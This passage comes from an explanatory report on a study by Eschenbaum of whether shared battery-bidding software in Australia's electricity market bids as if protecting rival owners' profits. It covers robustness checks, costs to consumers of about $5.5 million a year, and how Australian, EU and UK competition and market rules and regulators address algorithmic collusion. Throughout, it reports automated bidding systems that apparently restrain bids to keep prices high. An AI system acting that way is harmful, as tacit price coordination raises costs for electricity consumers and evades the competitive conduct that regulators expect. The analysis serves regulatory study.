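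Eschenbaum's estimate is the λ between 0 and 1 that minimizes the average of max(G + λH, 0)². In the example, this average is 10,000 at λ = 0, 625 at λ = 1/2, and zero for any λ of two-thirds or more.

### An estimated weight close to one

For both Tesla and Fluence, the estimated λ was above 0.75 and usually exactly 1 when the provider controlled 20–70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. The estimates are informative between about 30% and 70%, where giving weight to the other customers' profits made the model fit noticeably better and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. These shares count only batteries, so a provider with 50% has a much smaller share of the whole market, which also includes gas and hydroelectric plants.

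The provider's capacity near the market price belonged to 2.2 separate owners on average. Of the profit that the batteries appeared to protect, 83% went to companies other than the battery's owner. A regulator that looked only at ownership would treat these companies as independent competitors.

Below 30%, the extra weight did not improve the fit. Eschenbaum interprets this as a real threshold, because the sample was large enough to detect an improvement as big as the one above 30%. But a small provider's other customers have less to lose from a price cut, so even a full weight on their profits would improve the fit less. The behaviour might therefore also exist below 30% but have too small an effect to detect. Above 70%, too few cases involved several owners to test for it.

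Even with a λ of 1, the model may not fully explain the bids. In Eschenbaum's charts, the extra weight reduces the score by at most about 30%, so most of the profit that owners seem to have given up must have another explanation, such as costs missing from the model. The estimate also often equals 1 because the method caps it there. If the best-fitting weight were 3, the software would appear to give more weight to other customers than to the battery's owner, which would suggest that something else was behind the restraint.

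The test found no such effect in the markets for services that keep the grid's frequency stable, but the provider had almost no reason to protect its other customers there. All the simulated changes to its bids in those markets affected these customers by less than $5 in total, compared with $559,000 for energy bids.

### Checks on other explanations

Any bid that lowers the price hurts every battery selling at the time, whoever supplies its software. Eschenbaum therefore replaced the real group of same-provider batteries with placebo groups of the same number and similar capacity, drawn from batteries with other providers and owners. For either provider, none of the 500 placebo groups improved the fit as much as the real group did (p = 0.002). This is the strongest evidence that the pattern is specific to shared software and not a side effect of all batteries losing money when prices fall.

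As a second check, Eschenbaum looked at when the software submitted its bids. The test uses actual prices, which the software could not have known in advance, so a reasonable bid might look like a mistake in hindsight. If forecast errors explained the effect, it should be strongest in bids submitted long before dispatch. Instead, the effect was concentrated in rebids made within 15 minutes of dispatch, when forecasts are usually accurate, and disappeared in bids made more than an hour ahead.

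Owners may also have had costs that the model left out, such as extra battery wear. For each range of provider shares, Eschenbaum calculated the constant cost per MWh that would explain the bids just as well as a weight on other customers' profits. For Tesla, this cost was $16 in one range and $59 in another, and no constant cost was enough in the other two. For Fluence, it was $8, $11, $15 and $28 in the four ranges.

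Eschenbaum compares these amounts with a benchmark of about $11 and concludes that the required cost exceeds it in every range. But Fluence's lowest figure is clearly below the benchmark and the next is about equal to it, so this check is more convincing for Tesla than for Fluence. The benchmark also measures how far the estimated value of stored energy moved when Eschenbaum changed the numerical settings, not actual wear or contract costs.

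Finally, Eschenbaum tested the method on batteries with the same owner, who has reason to protect the profits of all of them. The estimated weight was about 1, as expected.

None of these checks directly tests whether one provider's customers all made the same mistake. If a forecast overestimated prices later in the evening, all the batteries using it would save too much energy and lose money. It is less clear that this would also make their restraint match the losses of the provider's other customers, so a shared mistake is a possible but not obvious explanation.

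### The effect on prices

If one battery had switched to the most profitable bid for its owner, the regional price would typically have fallen by $1.28/MWh. The average fall was $2.70, and in a tenth of cases it was more than $6. To estimate the cost to consumers, Eschenbaum multiplied each price difference by the region's demand in that five-minute interval. The total was $4.6 million over the sample and about $5.5 million a year, with $3.1 million attributed to Tesla's software and $2.4 million to Fluence's. (Scaling up the sample by the number of days alone would give about $5.1 million a year.)

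This amount is small for a market of this size. Batteries earned an average of $150,000 per megawatt in 2024, according to Currently Speaking. At that rate, the fleet with known providers would earn about $1 billion a year.

Eschenbaum considers the estimate conservative because it changes one owner's bid at a time, whereas an end to coordination would change several. The estimate also leaves out six days of extreme prices. But it could be too high, because energy that a battery sells at 6 p.m. is no longer available at 7 p.m., and the estimate counts the lower price at 6 p.m. while ignoring any increase at 7 p.m. A full answer would need a model in which all the batteries and power stations change their bids.

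The cost could grow as owners build more batteries. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* cites AEMO data for the June quarter of 2025, when prices averaged $478/MWh in periods when discharging batteries set the price, nearly three times the average when gas plants set it. Batteries save their energy for the most expensive hours, so this comparison is not itself evidence of market power.

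The study also provides little evidence about the simulated generators, because it covers batteries instead of power stations and the software may not use reinforcement learning. A provider could produce the same pattern without trial and error by programming its software to maximise the total profit of all its customers. The pattern could also emerge without anyone intending it, and the bids alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

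### Evidence from other markets

To Eschenbaum's knowledge, this is the first evidence on how shared bidding software affects competition, and the study cites no equivalent test from Texas, California or Europe. Texas would be an obvious place for one because it had 14.1 GW of batteries by July 2025, almost three times as much as in early 2023, and they had supplied more than 7 GW during the evening rise in demand.

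The closest comparisons come from outside electricity. Eschenbaum reports Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that American landlords using the same pricing algorithm set apartment rents as if they took each other's profits into account. According to the AEMC paper, Assad and colleagues found that average margins at German petrol stations rose by 9% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% where only two stations competed in a postcode area. These studies make the Australian result more plausible, but petrol stations and landlords post prices to customers instead of bidding in an auction.

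### When a high bid is lawful

Suppose generator A decides alone to bid €115 when demand is 150 MW. It tells the operator the truth about its plant and stays within the price cap. In many countries, this would not be illegal in itself. Competition law mainly targets agreements between competitors and the abuse of a dominant position, while market rules target false information. A would break the law if it agreed on the bid with B and C, or if it falsely reported a breakdown to keep capacity off the market.

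Australia's rules ban false or misleading bids and require a specific, verifiable reason for every rebid, but they do not require bids to equal cost. The AEMC paper notes that a generator may rebid because of what it expects to happen, even if that expectation is unreasonable. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper* (2026) argues that regulators cannot tell a legitimate rebid from one made simply to increase profit.

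An operator can still act against a lawful bid, since offer mitigation does not require it to show that the seller did anything wrong.

European law goes further. A dominant company can break Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union by charging unfair prices. REMIT, the EU regulation against abuse in wholesale energy markets, also bans trades that hold a price at an artificial level, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. Authorities could therefore investigate a large generator for a high bid even without an agreement or a false statement.

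These rules are harder to apply to programs that learn to collude tacitly, because their owners never communicate. The AEMC paper cites a 2021 article by Chan, who argues that Australian competition law does not prohibit such collusion and notes that no court has decided the question. Shared software raises a different issue, since a provider could coordinate its customers without their contacting each other. To prove that, an authority would need to know what the software maximises, whose data it uses and what the owners understood. An authority could use Eschenbaum's estimate to justify investigating these points, but not to establish them.

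### Responses in Australia

The AEMC paper argued that the Australian market was increasingly vulnerable to algorithmic collusion. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023, and customers barely respond to the price. In 2021, the market moved from half-hourly to five-minute settlement, which increased daily interactions between competitors from 48 to 288. The staff expected forward contracts to reduce the risk, but by less over time.

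The paper presented no evidence of collusion by Australian bidding software. Its evidence on learning algorithms came from Calvano and colleagues' simulations of sellers. It also stated that collusion is less likely under uniform pricing than under pay-as-bid pricing, but Fabra found the opposite in a model of repeated auctions.

The July 2024 working paper mainly advised publishing only the information needed for efficient bidding, and in particular not revealing a competitor's ability to store or generate electricity. The disclosure reform made battery charge levels public in July 2025, before the AEMC had released the paper. WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (2025) reported the paper's publication in September 2025.

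The staff also recommended a working group with the AER and the competition authority, and measures to make demand more responsive. They did not favour restricting all bidding software, because the software can lower costs and help small batteries take part in the market.

In its August 2026 compliance bulletin, the AER says it expects bids made through an outside provider to be independent and to reflect each owner's own equipment, constraints and commercial aims. Software that gave weight to a rival owner's profits would be hard to reconcile with this expectation. The regulator considers automated bidding riskier when bids go straight to the market operator and the owner cannot check or change them first. Owners remain responsible for their bids, and providers may also be liable for breaches. The bulletin is based on legally binding rules and competition law but has no legal force of its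 own.

The AER also suggests that owners record the instructions and triggers behind each automated rebid. It would accept system logs that show the inputs, the decision logic and the resulting bid. These logs could help establish whether the software used another customer's data.

Providers and consumer advocates disagree about how much more the AER should do. In April 2026, before Eschenbaum's study appeared, Fluence opposed a proposal to label rebids made with algorithms. It argued that many companies would label every bid, and that the AER could already request the records. The Justice and Equity Centre wanted the regulator to monitor the risk of implicit collusion through AI-generated bids.

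### Responses in Europe and Britain

The EU added rules on algorithmic trading to REMIT in 2024. Companies that trade wholesale energy this way must have controls that keep their systems reliable and prevent erroneous orders. They must also keep records and notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU's energy regulatory agency. These duties help authorities find out who uses algorithms, but a program can meet every technical requirement and still learn to bid above cost.

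The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, have limited relevance to high bids because they cover exclusionary abuses, in which a dominant company shuts out competitors. According to *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the conduct must depart from normal competition and be capable of excluding rivals. A's €115 bid instead helps its rivals, because B and C sell more at a higher price. Article 102's separate ban on unfair prices still applies.

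Market shares would be another obstacle. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026), dominance is generally unlikely, but possible, below a 40% share. Eschenbaum found an effect from about 30%, measured as a share of battery capacity near the market price rather than of all electricity sales.

Companies can also hold a dominant position jointly. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted article, interprets the guidelines to mean that shared pricing algorithms could support a finding of joint dominance. Joint dominance is not itself illegal, so an authority would still have to show that the companies had abused their position.

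British guidance addresses trading more directly. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) warns that companies could breach competition law by using artificial intelligence to fix bids or exchange sensitive information with competitors. In some circumstances, using it could also amount to abuse of a dominant position. Ofgem advises companies to test their systems for possible breaches and keep an audit trail. But it also gives reinforcement learning as an example of a technique that nobody can fully test or explain, so passing a test would not guarantee that a learning bidder will behave competitively.

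In June 2026, Ofgem asked companies how they check that their systems work safely and fairly, including systems that affect pricing and how the market functions. It proposed no new legal requirements. Ofgem's further consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, proposes good practice guidance on such checks.

A company can test its own software this way, but it cannot normally see its competitors' settings or private data. Eschenbaum's test depended on comparing many owners' bids and knowing which owners shared a provider. The consultancy Frontier Economics (2026) lists sector-wide monitoring as a theme of its response to Ofgem. Monitoring shared bidding software across the sector would require a register of which provider each plant uses. Eschenbaum had to compile this information by hand.
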